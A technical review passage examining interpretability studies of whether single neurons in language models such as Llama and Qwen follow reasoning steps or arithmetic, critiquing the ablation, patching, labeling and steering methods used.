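The claim that the activity is necessary comes from an ablation. Rai and Yao added random noise to the value vectors of their chosen neurons and reran the GSM8K test. Accuracy fell from 16.83% (about 222 of 1,319 answers correct) to 4.54% (about 60). Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons lowered accuracy to 11.37% (about 150).

The comparison looks decisive until one works out how much noise each group received. In the notation used earlier, the change to each neuron's contribution was

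$$m_i \mathbf{v}_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i(\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) = m_i\mathbf{v}_i + m_i\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the noise. The activation multiplies the noise as well as the value vector, so a more active neuron adds more noise to the residual stream. On the standard prompt, the chosen neurons had an average activation of 2.51 and the random ones 1.15. The chosen neurons therefore received about 2.2 times as much noise. On the other six prompts the ratio is smaller, between about 1.4 and 1.9, but always in the same direction.

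Some of the extra damage may thus come from the larger dose. Nobody has published the same test with matched doses, so it is hard to say how much. Random neurons with similar average activations would make a fairer comparison.

Even a matched ablation test would not show whether these neurons follow the steps of a solution. They promote "+", "=" and "So", and a model that has trouble writing an equals sign will have trouble finishing a worked solution. Ablating them could therefore disrupt the model's output even if the neurons only help to write words and symbols.

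The same search found 112 neurons in Llama 3 8B that promote this kind of vocabulary, so such neurons are not unique to Llama 2. But the test could not single out the important ones, because adding a little noise to only 10 to 20 random neurons cut the model's accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%. Rai and Yao think the noise pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. The same effect may explain some of the loss on Llama 2, where disrupting random neurons also reduced the number of correct answers by a third.

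### The case of neuron 609

Other claims about step-following are based on the activations of a single neuron. One comes from a researcher who had spent about a week exploring Qwen2 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. In December 2025, the researcher reported that neuron 609 in layer 24 was strongly active on "=", "*" and numbers, and that its activation oscillated in sync with the mathematical steps.

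The researcher called the results preliminary and warned that the sample and the model were small. The main experiments, which used six problems, included an ablation of layer 24 that lowered the correct token's logit by 0.20 on average. The ablation removed the output of the whole MLP block, which has 8,960 neurons, so it doesn't show whether neuron 609 contributed anything.

Most steps contain one equation with words on either side, so a neuron that is active only on "=", "*" and digits will have about one burst of activity per step. The oscillation is therefore expected from the first half of the description and adds no evidence that the neuron follows the reasoning.

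Comparing a neuron's activations on different texts can show whether it responds to the steps of a solution or only to its words and symbols. The predictions below are for two imaginary neurons, one that responds only to digits and mathematical symbols and one that responds only to calculation steps.

| Text | Symbol neuron | Step neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "One box holds 3 * 4 = 12 pens. Two boxes hold 12 * 2 = 24 pens." | two bursts | two bursts |
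| "Three rows of four make twelve pens in a box. Two boxes hold twenty-four." | flat | two bursts |
| "The label on the first box is A=3*4. The label on the second is B=12*2." | two bursts | flat |

In a normal maths solution, as in the first row, the steps and symbols occur together, so the neurons have the same trace. Plotting more such solutions would confirm this pattern but not help explain it, and neither would using a larger model or a longer problem while the steps and symbols still coincide. The second and third rows are the informative ones, but the published description of neuron 609 includes no cases like them.

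A neuron's activation can also rise and fall regularly because of position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that are on in some ranges of token positions and off in others, and they call some of them "oscillatory". The strongest examples have the same pattern on Wikipedia articles, maths problems and computer code, so the pattern does not depend on content. These neurons were more clear-cut in the smaller OPT models. Qwen2 and Llama encode position differently and may have nothing similar. A simple check is to add a paragraph of ordinary text before the solution and see whether the peaks move with the equations.

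Claims about whole layers have a related weakness. *CryptoX* (2025) gives models questions with some words in code, which they must decode before answering. It scales activations to a range from 0 to 10, counts the highly active neurons in each layer, and concludes that neurons activate in the order of the subtasks. But the count can rise and fall with the subtasks even if no individual neuron does, because different neurons may be highly active each time. The instructions, the coded words and the question also contain different tokens, so a change in the count may reflect the kind of text the model is processing.

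### A direct test of the confound

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for the same confusion between words and reasoning on a large scale, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Earlier studies had treated features chosen this way as "reasoning features".

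They then took passages of ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. In one version, they put three such tokens at the start of the passage. If a feature responds to reasoning, a few stray words should have little effect on it. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. Counting only large effects, the share was between 23% and 66% in the three main models.

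Features that passed this test went on to a harder one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's top examples to generate a hypothesis about what activated it, then wrote texts intended to show that the feature didn't track reasoning. Some were passages without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that should leave it inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down", "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

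The definition is strict, because a feature must not activate on reasoning-like phrases in other text and must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that followed reasoning imperfectly could easily fail. The test is also for reasoning in general, so a feature for one kind of step, such as subtraction, might fail even if it follows that step well.

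It is unclear how far the result applies to neurons. Ma and colleagues argue that the training of a sparse autoencoder favors simple, stable cues. Training penalizes the autoencoder for each direction it uses, so it can reduce the penalty by keeping a recurring word such as "wait" and dropping the more varied patterns that go with it. Neurons don't come from that kind of training and may not have the same bias. But they respond to unrelated things more often than sparse autoencoder features do, so they might fail the same tests for other reasons. Nobody has yet tested Rai and Yao's neurons with token injection, though the method would suit them well. A test could insert "So", "Then" and "+" into a news article and record which of the 113 neurons become active.

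### Neurons that respond to more than symbols

Some neurons respond to a calculation in more than one form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. For each form, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

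They also studied calculations that Llama 3 8B got right in one form and wrong in another. At the last token before the answer, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from word problems or code into equations corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. A neuron that was active only after a minus sign couldn't have this effect, because the successful run might have no minus sign.

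However, the neurons could be shared across forms because they represent the answer itself. Naganna and colleagues recorded activations at the final token, where the model is about to write the result. Neurons that promote "6" would help the model answer both "21 - 15 =" and the same problem in words, and copying their activations from one prompt to the other would promote "6" there too. Each prompt also contained a single calculation, so the experiment doesn't show how these neurons behave from one step of a longer solution to the next.

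The best evidence for neurons that follow a multi-step computation comes from much smaller models. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained models similar to GPT-2 to track a changing state and write it down after every change. One of their tasks works like the minute hand of a clock. The model reads a list of moves, such as 20, 30 and 15 minutes, and writes where the hand is after each: 20, 50, 5. With 60 positions and 60 possible moves, there are 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given position. For example, the hand reaches 5 from 50 with a move of 15, or from 40 with a move of 25.

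They did most of their neuron analysis on a harder task with the same number of states, in which the state is a rearrangement of five objects. Many neurons in the late layers were active for combinations of starting state and change that lead to the same new state, however different those combinations were. They could match 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a resulting state, and 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. About 15.5% of the last-layer neurons were active on all 60 combinations that lead to their state and on no others.

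Such a neuron does more than detect symbols. No single input token determines whether it is active, because the same move leads to a different state from each starting point. But the state is also the next token the model writes. A neuron that represents the state "5" on the clock therefore also helps to write "5", and the training task never separates the two.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the most recent written state with a false one. The model then gave the right next state only 1.7% of the time, because it relied on the written token. After training on examples with errors of this kind, it was right 89.6% of the time, so a model can learn to recover from a false state.

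They also trained models on solutions with some of the states left out. A classifier could read the next three states from these models' residual stream. The models had therefore worked out states before writing them, including some they might never write. Neurons that responded to those unwritten states would be a much stronger example of following a computation, but the classifier read the whole vector and didn't identify individual neurons. The models were also small and trained only on this kind of task. It is unknown whether a general language model has similar neurons when it solves a word problem.

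### Step numbers in the whole layer

There is good evidence that in general models the residual stream as a whole carries information about progress through a solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems under the headings "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They recorded the model's internal state at the token just before each heading and trained classifiers to recognize which step came next. For Step 1, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate at every layer. For Steps 3 to 5, they were less accurate in the early layers and close to perfect in the deeper layers of the standard models.

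Sun and colleagues tested whether the "Step" headings could explain the classifiers' accuracy. When the prompt asked for no particular format, the model wrote "Step" headings in 64.5% of its solutions. In the rest, it used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text. The original classifiers also worked on these other formats, with accuracies above 84% at the best layers, compared with about 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled step numbers. The model's state therefore reflects progress through the solution even without "Step" headings.

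Later steps come later in the text, so the classifiers may rely partly on how much the model has written. They carried over to MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, with accuracies of at least 85%, which makes a plain count of tokens a less likely explanation. But the step number alone doesn't show whether the model is subtracting, dividing or restating the question.

Each classifier combines thousands of numbers, so its success doesn't imply that any one neuron's activation rises at Step 3. The information may be spread over many neurons, each changing only slightly. Sun and colleagues don't identify which MLP neurons and attention heads produce the pattern.

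## What do single neurons do when the model works out a sum?

Researchers know far more about what single neurons do in one calculation than in a multi-step solution. A prompt such as "226 - 68 =" is a few tokens long and has one right answer. Researchers can also make thousands of variants by changing the numbers and keeping the symbols, then check whether a neuron responds to the symbols or to the quantities.

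Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used prompts of this kind to study four open models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, and the older Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens (a number, an operator, another number and "="). Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it must produce the whole answer, 158, in a single prediction at "=". All the activations described below come from that position.

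### Finding the neurons that matter

Rai and Yao picked neurons by the words they promote. Nikankin and colleagues picked them by their effect on the answer, using a method called activation patching. The software first runs the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saves one neuron's activation. It then runs "226 - 68 =" with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron contributes to the answer, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. The size of the effect is

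$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other problem (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the swap halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, both terms are 1 and so is $E$. The effects are averages over 100 prompts for each operation, all of which the model had answered correctly.

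In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (the separate units inside an attention block) copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" position. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then build the answer. In each of these 16 layers, only a few neurons had a large effect.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average activations. They measured how well the reduced model still worked with a score they call faithfulness. It is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component set to its average activation scores 0. Faithfulness was 0.96 for a circuit with a few attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and it stayed high when the later blocks kept only 200 neurons per layer.

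A high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the largest logit is 20 and the right answer's logit is 19, their ratio is 0.95, but the wrong token is still about 2.7 times ($e^1$) as likely as the right one.

The top neurons differ somewhat between operations. An average pair of operations shares about 70% of its top neurons, since 54% of the neurons in at least one of the two sets are in both.

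### One neuron, every pair of numbers

Nikankin and colleagues plotted one neuron's activation at one token, "=", over many problems. Their heat maps have the first number on one axis and the second on the other, both from 0 to 300, and color shows the activation. An activation trace instead shows one neuron at many tokens, so a trace of a solution containing "226 - 68 =" would include just one point from this grid.

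The shape of the colored region suggests what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to the size of one number produces a horizontal or vertical band. In subtraction, problems with the same answer lie along a diagonal, so a neuron that responds to a range of answers produces a diagonal stripe. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 has such a stripe, covering answers from 150 to 180. Some other examples from Llama 3 8B are:

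| Neuron | Operation | Problems on which it is most active | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| L30N8806 | subtraction | the two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006 |
| L31N9208 | addition | the answer is roughly 240 to 300 | 254, 255, 253 |
| L17N1463 | addition | the numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792 |
| L16N10226 | addition | the numbers are small | 922, 169, 322 |

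The activation of these neurons depends on the numbers in a sum, not only on its symbols. A neuron that responded only to "-" or "=" would have the same color across its grid. Neuron 12439 is highly active on "226 - 68 =", where the answer is 158, but should be much less active on "226 - 168 =", where the answer is 58. In a trace, it would peak at some equals signs and not at others. However, the grid covers only bare sums, so it doesn't show what else activates the neuron in ordinary text.

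Neurons that respond to both numbers often promote the matching answers. Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics, meaning simple rules that help without solving the whole problem. Neurons that respond to one number at a time often promote tokens with no clear link to the answer, as the last neuron in the table does. These indirect heuristics probably supply information to later layers, so their vocabulary projections are weak evidence of their role.

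### How small contributions add up

Narrowing the answer to the range 150 to 180 still leaves 31 candidates. The model reaches 158 because many neurons each raise the logits of a different set of numbers, and 158 is in more of these sets than any other number. The table below gives invented contributions from three neurons, each adding 0.5 to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
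|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 157 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 168 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 148 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With one neuron of each kind, 158 is only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as 157. With ten of each kind, its logit is 5 higher than that of 157, which makes it about 148 times as likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They contrast it with memorizing every sum and with the method children learn, which is to work through the digits in order.

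### Labeling the neurons

To label thousands of neurons, Nikankin and colleagues wrote templates for the patterns they had seen, such as a number or an answer that falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits. For each template, a program lists all $k$ problems that fit it and the $k$ problems on which a neuron ranks highest. The neuron gets the label if the two lists share at least 60% of their problems.

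About 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 problems fit the label "subtraction answers from 150 to 180". A neuron gets this label if about 2,500 or more of its top 4,200 problems are among them. A random ranking would put only about 9% there, so the rule is much stricter than chance, but up to 40% of a neuron's top problems can still be outside the range. For templates about the answer, the program ranks problems by the activation multiplied by the right answer's score in the neuron's vocabulary projection. This product measures how much the neuron promotes the right answer, including when both factors are negative.

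The program labeled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, but it compared each neuron with hundreds of templates and could give it several labels, which made a high percentage easier to reach. The labels can also be too broad. L29N1647 is labeled "answer divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 16, and nine are multiples of 32. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the categories and that the model may use different ones.

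### Removing neurons by label

If the labels are right, removing all the neurons with one label should mainly lower accuracy on the problems that fit it. For each label, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems that fitted and 100 that didn't, then set the neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others fell by less. The model still solved most of the fitting problems, partly because each problem also fits other labels, whose neurons were still working.

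They also took individual problems and removed neurons whose labels fitted each problem. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons with fitting labels from each layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in earlier versions saved during training.

This comparison is better than one with random neurons, since both groups came from the neurons that matter for arithmetic. But part of the difference follows from the design, because neurons with fitting labels tend to be the active ones on that problem, and setting a nearly inactive neuron to zero changes little. The experiment shows that the labels can predict which neurons contribute to a given answer, but not that a label fully describes any one neuron.

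### When the model gets a sum wrong

On these short prompts, Llama 3 8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions correctly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong answers had more neurons, on average, with rules that fit the problem. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the mistakes came from a shortage of such neurons.

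However, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower when the model was wrong. So the model can get a sum wrong without any neuron being obviously inactive or overactive. Many neurons may each contribute a little too weakly, which would be very hard to see in the trace of one neuron.

### Neurons with repeating patterns

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a more orderly account of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. They first located directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, by swapping the values along those directions between prompts and checking that the output changed as predicted. They then searched layer 18 for neurons whose value vectors align strongly with these directions.

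The 28 neurons identified for addition make up 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons differently, multiplying each activation by the sensitivity of the model's top prediction to it. Its top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on one method.

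As the sum increases, the activations of these neurons rise and fall at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same interval work as a group. Each neuron's value vector, multiplied by its activation, can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and the group's arrows add up to one that points to a position on a circle. For the neurons with interval 5, this position gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 5. A single neuron's activation doesn't give the remainder, because the direction depends on the whole group. Together, the groups narrow down the answer. For 18 + 4, the interval-20 group indicates 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and an interval-50 group would indicate 22 or 72, so only 22 fits both.

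Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd from even. Neuron 10297 responds when an even number plus an odd one gives an odd sum, and neuron 1712 responds when two even numbers give an even sum. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction within the part of the residual stream that carries the answer, but they have opposite effects because neuron 1712's activation is always negative. A plot that dropped negative values would show nothing for it. When Feucht and colleagues set both neurons to zero, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighboring numbers of the opposite parity.

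The same neurons also contribute when the prompt has no digits or mathematical symbols. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from this question into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. They repeated this with questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. The model output the correct sum 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the number into a month.

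This is some of the strongest evidence that neurons in a general model can take part in a step of a calculation rather than only respond to its symbols. The sum, 14, isn't in the question, and the model never writes it. However, the step is always addition, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

### Digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the heuristic neurons belong to larger groups, each of which handles one digit of the answer. In 347 + 231, one group would calculate 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and another 3 + 2, all at the same time. This would be surprising in Llama 3, because it reads 347 as a single token and writes 578 as another.

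To find the groups, they gave the model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers. Each prompt began with a solved example, and no column required carrying. For each neuron, they calculated a Fisher score, which compares how much the activation differs between kinds of problem with how much it varies within each kind. A neuron scores highly for the units digit if its activation is similar on all problems with 7 + 1 in the units column and different on problems with, say, 2 + 3.

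They then swapped activations between 200 pairs of problems. For example, copying only the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed in exactly the intended way.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
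| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are far higher than one would expect if the groups were unrelated to particular digits, but the separation is imperfect. Swapping the units group for addition in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised by 11 points the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed.

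The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer belonged to at least one digit group for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Swapping this many neurons reveals little about any one of them. A neuron might have a high Fisher score because it reflects the digits in the question, even if it has little effect on the answer.

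To connect the two accounts, Baeumel and colleagues plotted the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in ten layers of Llama 3 8B. Neuron 136 in layer 19, from the units group, responds to even answers. Neuron 2705 in layer 23, from the hundreds group, responds to answers from 900 to 999. Both rules depend on a single digit of the answer, as the digit account predicts. But they describe this as a small, exploratory check, and some heuristics fit the digit account less well because they depend on more than one digit. Whether a number falls between 150 and 180 depends on its hundreds and tens digits, and whether it is divisible by 7 depends on all its digits.

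Carrying is another difficulty for the digit account. The main experiments would exclude 226 - 68, because subtracting 8 from 6 requires borrowing from the tens. In a separate test on addition, Baeumel and colleagues swapped in a units group from a problem that required a carry. The last digit usually changed without the extra 1 appearing in the tens column. They conclude that the model probably works out carries elsewhere, so the digit groups can't be the whole mechanism.

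The way a model splits numbers also changes where to look in a trace. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that, at the equals sign, many of its neurons were sensitive to the hundreds calculation, a smaller group was sensitive to the tens but faded after a few layers, and none were sensitive to the units. The model apparently leaves the units for a later token. Llama 2 also splits numbers into digits, so its activity related to one sum may be spread over every digit of the answer rather than concentrated at "=".

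### Do the same neurons work in words and code?

Naganna and colleagues found that equations, word problems and Python code share important neurons. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the shared set has 784 neurons. Keeping only the shared neurons and averaging out the rest of the late MLP layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, once the set was large enough. Removing only the shared neurons made performance fall rapidly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

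Naganna and colleagues applied the 60% labeling rule separately to each form. For addition, 53.9% of the labeled neurons had the same types of label in all three forms, compared with about 5% when they shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the figure was 20% to 25%, also well above chance. Partial agreement was more common, so a neuron's role often seems similar but not identical across forms.

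The labels support the suspicion that many of these neurons are shared because they represent the answer. For addition written as equations, the program assigned 2,304 labels to the shared neurons. Of these, 1,813 (79%) describe the result and 406 describe one of the two numbers being added.

The form of a problem still affects the model's accuracy. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B answered 96.9% correctly when they were written as code, 75.4% as equations and 65.3% as word problems. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a successful form into a failed one corrected 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors, a smaller share than for addition and subtraction.

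Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared neurons across a much wider range of tasks, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Twenty of the 46 tasks tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic in digits and in words, logic and computer code. The others tested language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers estimated every neuron's effect on the answer from pairs of similar prompts, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects.

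On average, two formal tasks shared 14.2% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.1% for a formal task and a task of another kind. Replacing the activations of one formal task's top neurons with those from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy by 32.0 percentage points on other formal tasks, but by only 3.0 points on tasks of other kinds. These neurons therefore seem fairly specific to formal problems.

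The 14.2% overlap is still modest, since it means two formal tasks share only about a quarter of their top neurons. It also doesn't show that the shared neurons do the same thing in each task. A neuron that matters for both subtraction and logic could have a different role in each, or could help with something both require, such as giving a short answer.

### From one sum to a written solution

These experiments prompted models to answer immediately and recorded the neurons at the last token before the answer, not while a model wrote out a chain of thought. No published study appears to follow these neurons through a full written solution. Naganna and colleagues, whose word problems come closest, leave problems with several steps to future work.

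A chain of thought breaks a problem into single calculations, so the same neurons could plausibly be active at each equals sign in a solution. Some models can do little more than one calculation at a time. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 - 48, and it answered at most 12% correctly. But a written solution also gives the model other ways to reach a result. For example, if the text already says "she has 6 left", the model can complete "21 - 15 =" by copying the 6.

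Choosing the neurons on correctly answered prompts makes sense for finding out how a successful calculation works, but it could also miss neurons that contribute mainly to mistakes. This gap is widest for the older models. Pythia 6.9B answered only 4% of the subtractions correctly and GPT-J 9%, so their subtraction circuits describe a small minority of their attempts at subtraction.

Even if the neurons behave the same way in a full solution, any one neuron's activations would be hard to recognize as reasoning. Neuron 12439 would probably stay low through most school word problems, which have smaller answers, and then peak when a subtraction gave 163. Its activation also wouldn't show whether the problem called for a subtraction. If a solution should have added 226 and 68 but subtracted them instead, the neurons could still produce 158 as usual.

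## Does neuron activity differ between correct and incorrect solutions?

Neuron activity differs on average between correct and incorrect solutions, and researchers have used the differences to choose between solutions and to raise a model's accuracy slightly. But the main studies average or count neuron activity over a whole solution, or over its opening words, so they don't show where in the solution the difference arises. Incorrect solutions also tend to come from harder problems, run longer and switch approaches more often, and any of these could explain the difference.

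### Neurons that are more active in good solutions

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, sampled several solutions to each problem they took from the MATH training set. They sorted the solutions by final answer, then checked them by hand and discarded any that reached the right answer through faulty working. A "good" solution here therefore needs sound working as well as the right answer, while most studies require only the right answer.

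The model then read the solutions, and the software calculated each neuron's average strength of activation on the good ones, $m^{+}$, and on the bad ones, $m^{-}$. Tang and colleagues took the neurons in the top 10% by the ratio

$$r = \frac{m^{+}}{m^{-}}$$

and kept those above a threshold of about 1.15. They used a ratio because typical activations vary between layers, which makes it hard to set one threshold for a plain difference.

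To test the selected neurons, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by 1.1 while the model solved the MATH test problems. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 47.71% to 50.11%, which is about 120 more correct answers on the 5,000 problems. Accuracy was 47.35% when they amplified an equal number of random neurons instead, and 47.34% when they amplified the most active neurons. Four other models gained between 1.9 and 2.5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the researchers tried several thresholds and multipliers on MATH problems and describe no separate set for choosing among them, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

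A ratio behaves badly when its denominator is close to zero, as these invented neurons show.

| Neuron | Average on good solutions | Average on bad solutions | Difference | Ratio | Above 1.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 | yes |
| B | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.11 | no |
| C | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | no |

Neuron A easily passes the search's test even though it is almost inactive on both kinds of solution. Neuron B fails, although its activation differs between them by 30 times as much. Multiplying A's activation by 1.1 would only raise it from 0.02 to 0.022, which would hardly affect the output, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from selected neurons with larger activations. Neuron C fails because it is more active on bad solutions. A neuron that marked errors would fail for the same reason, so this search could not have found one.

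The ratio also ignores sign, because the study's algorithm measures the size of an activation. A gated neuron that averaged 2 on good solutions and −2 on bad ones would have a ratio of about 1, even though it pushed the output in opposite directions.

Setting the selected neurons to zero in Llama 3.2 3B caused what Tang and colleagues call a catastrophic failure on the test problems, while zeroing random neurons did little damage. As in Rai and Yao's ablation, some of the extra damage may be simply because the selected neurons are more active than random ones.

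Some of the selected neurons seem to reflect a problem's topic. Tang and colleagues repeated the search within each of the seven MATH subjects and looked for neurons that were selected in only one. The geometry neurons included neuron 1806 in layer 26, which promotes "radius", and neuron 1727 in the same layer, which promotes "sphere". Perhaps the good solutions used the radius and the bad ones left it out, or perhaps the model solved more of the problems about spheres. Neither explanation would make these neurons a general measure of sound reasoning.

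### Neurons whose average changes sign

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. In a preliminary study, they had Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, generate eight solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, and kept the 15 problems with exactly four correct and four incorrect solutions. They then ran these 120 solutions through two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and recorded the neurons' activations.

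Neuron 3028 in layer 27 had substantially higher average activation in correct solutions. Neurons 246 and 1908 in layer 26 had the opposite pattern. Dong and colleagues plotted these neurons because of their strong contrasts, but some strong contrasts will arise by chance in a search over so many neurons. The recordings also show how a small model's neurons respond to a larger model's mistakes, and those neurons may behave differently when the small model makes its own.

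They next trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to predict whether a solution was correct. It used the activations at the last token of the reasoning, just before the final answer. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, was 0.76 for the 1.7B model and 0.72 for the 4B model, and guessing would give 0.5. On problems from AMC 12, another American school contest, the AUROC was 0.71 for the 1.7B model and 0.67 for the 4B model.

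These scores come from very few solutions. The unrounded AIME figures, 0.7639 and 0.7153, equal 110 and 103 correctly ordered pairs out of 144, as a test on 12 right and 12 wrong solutions would give. The AMC figures match 78 and 74 pairs out of 110, which would mean 21 solutions, split 10 and 11 between right and wrong in some order. With so few solutions, the standard error is about 0.1.

The software split the solutions into training and test data at random, which may also have helped the probe, because it could train on some solutions to a problem and be tested on others. The right solutions to an AIME problem all have the same final answer, and the activations just before that answer may well reflect it. The probe could have learned which answer was right for a given problem without learning anything about sound reasoning. Its input was 131,072 neurons, roughly three-quarters of those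 in the 1.7B model, so its success is weak evidence about any single neuron.

The main part of the study introduces AdaRAS, a method for steering a model toward right answers. It gives each neuron the score

$$S = \text{average over pairs of } \left(\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}\right),$$

where $\bar{a}^{+}$ is the neuron's mean activation over all the tokens of a right solution and $\bar{a}^{-}$ is its mean over a wrong solution to the same problem. A neuron qualifies only if its overall average is positive for one kind of solution and negative for the other. AdaRAS then keeps the 50 qualifying neurons with the largest scores, about 0.03% of the total.

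If a neuron averages 0.4 on correct solutions and −0.2 on incorrect ones, its score is 0.6. With a steering strength of 0.3, the software adds 0.18 to its activation at every token the model processes. Ranking by difference avoids the problem of small denominators, because a neuron averaging 0.01 and −0.01 would rank very low. But the sign rule excludes a neuron that averages 3 and 2, however consistent the difference, because both averages are positive. The rule also depends on whether an average over thousands of tokens is above or below zero, and a neuron can average close to zero even if its activation is often strongly positive or negative.

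AdaRAS steers the model only on problems that a second classifier, the gate, predicts it will get wrong. For Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy rose from 47.83% to 60.87% on AIME 2024 and from 40.91% to 54.55% on AIME 2025. Dong and colleagues set aside some problems for finding the neurons, which left 23 and 22 for testing, so each gain is three more problems solved. The table converts their other percentages in the same way.

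| Qwen3 1.7B | AIME 2024, out of 23 | AIME 2025, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |
| AdaRAS without the sign rule | 12 | 10 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| Steering random neurons | 8 | 6 |
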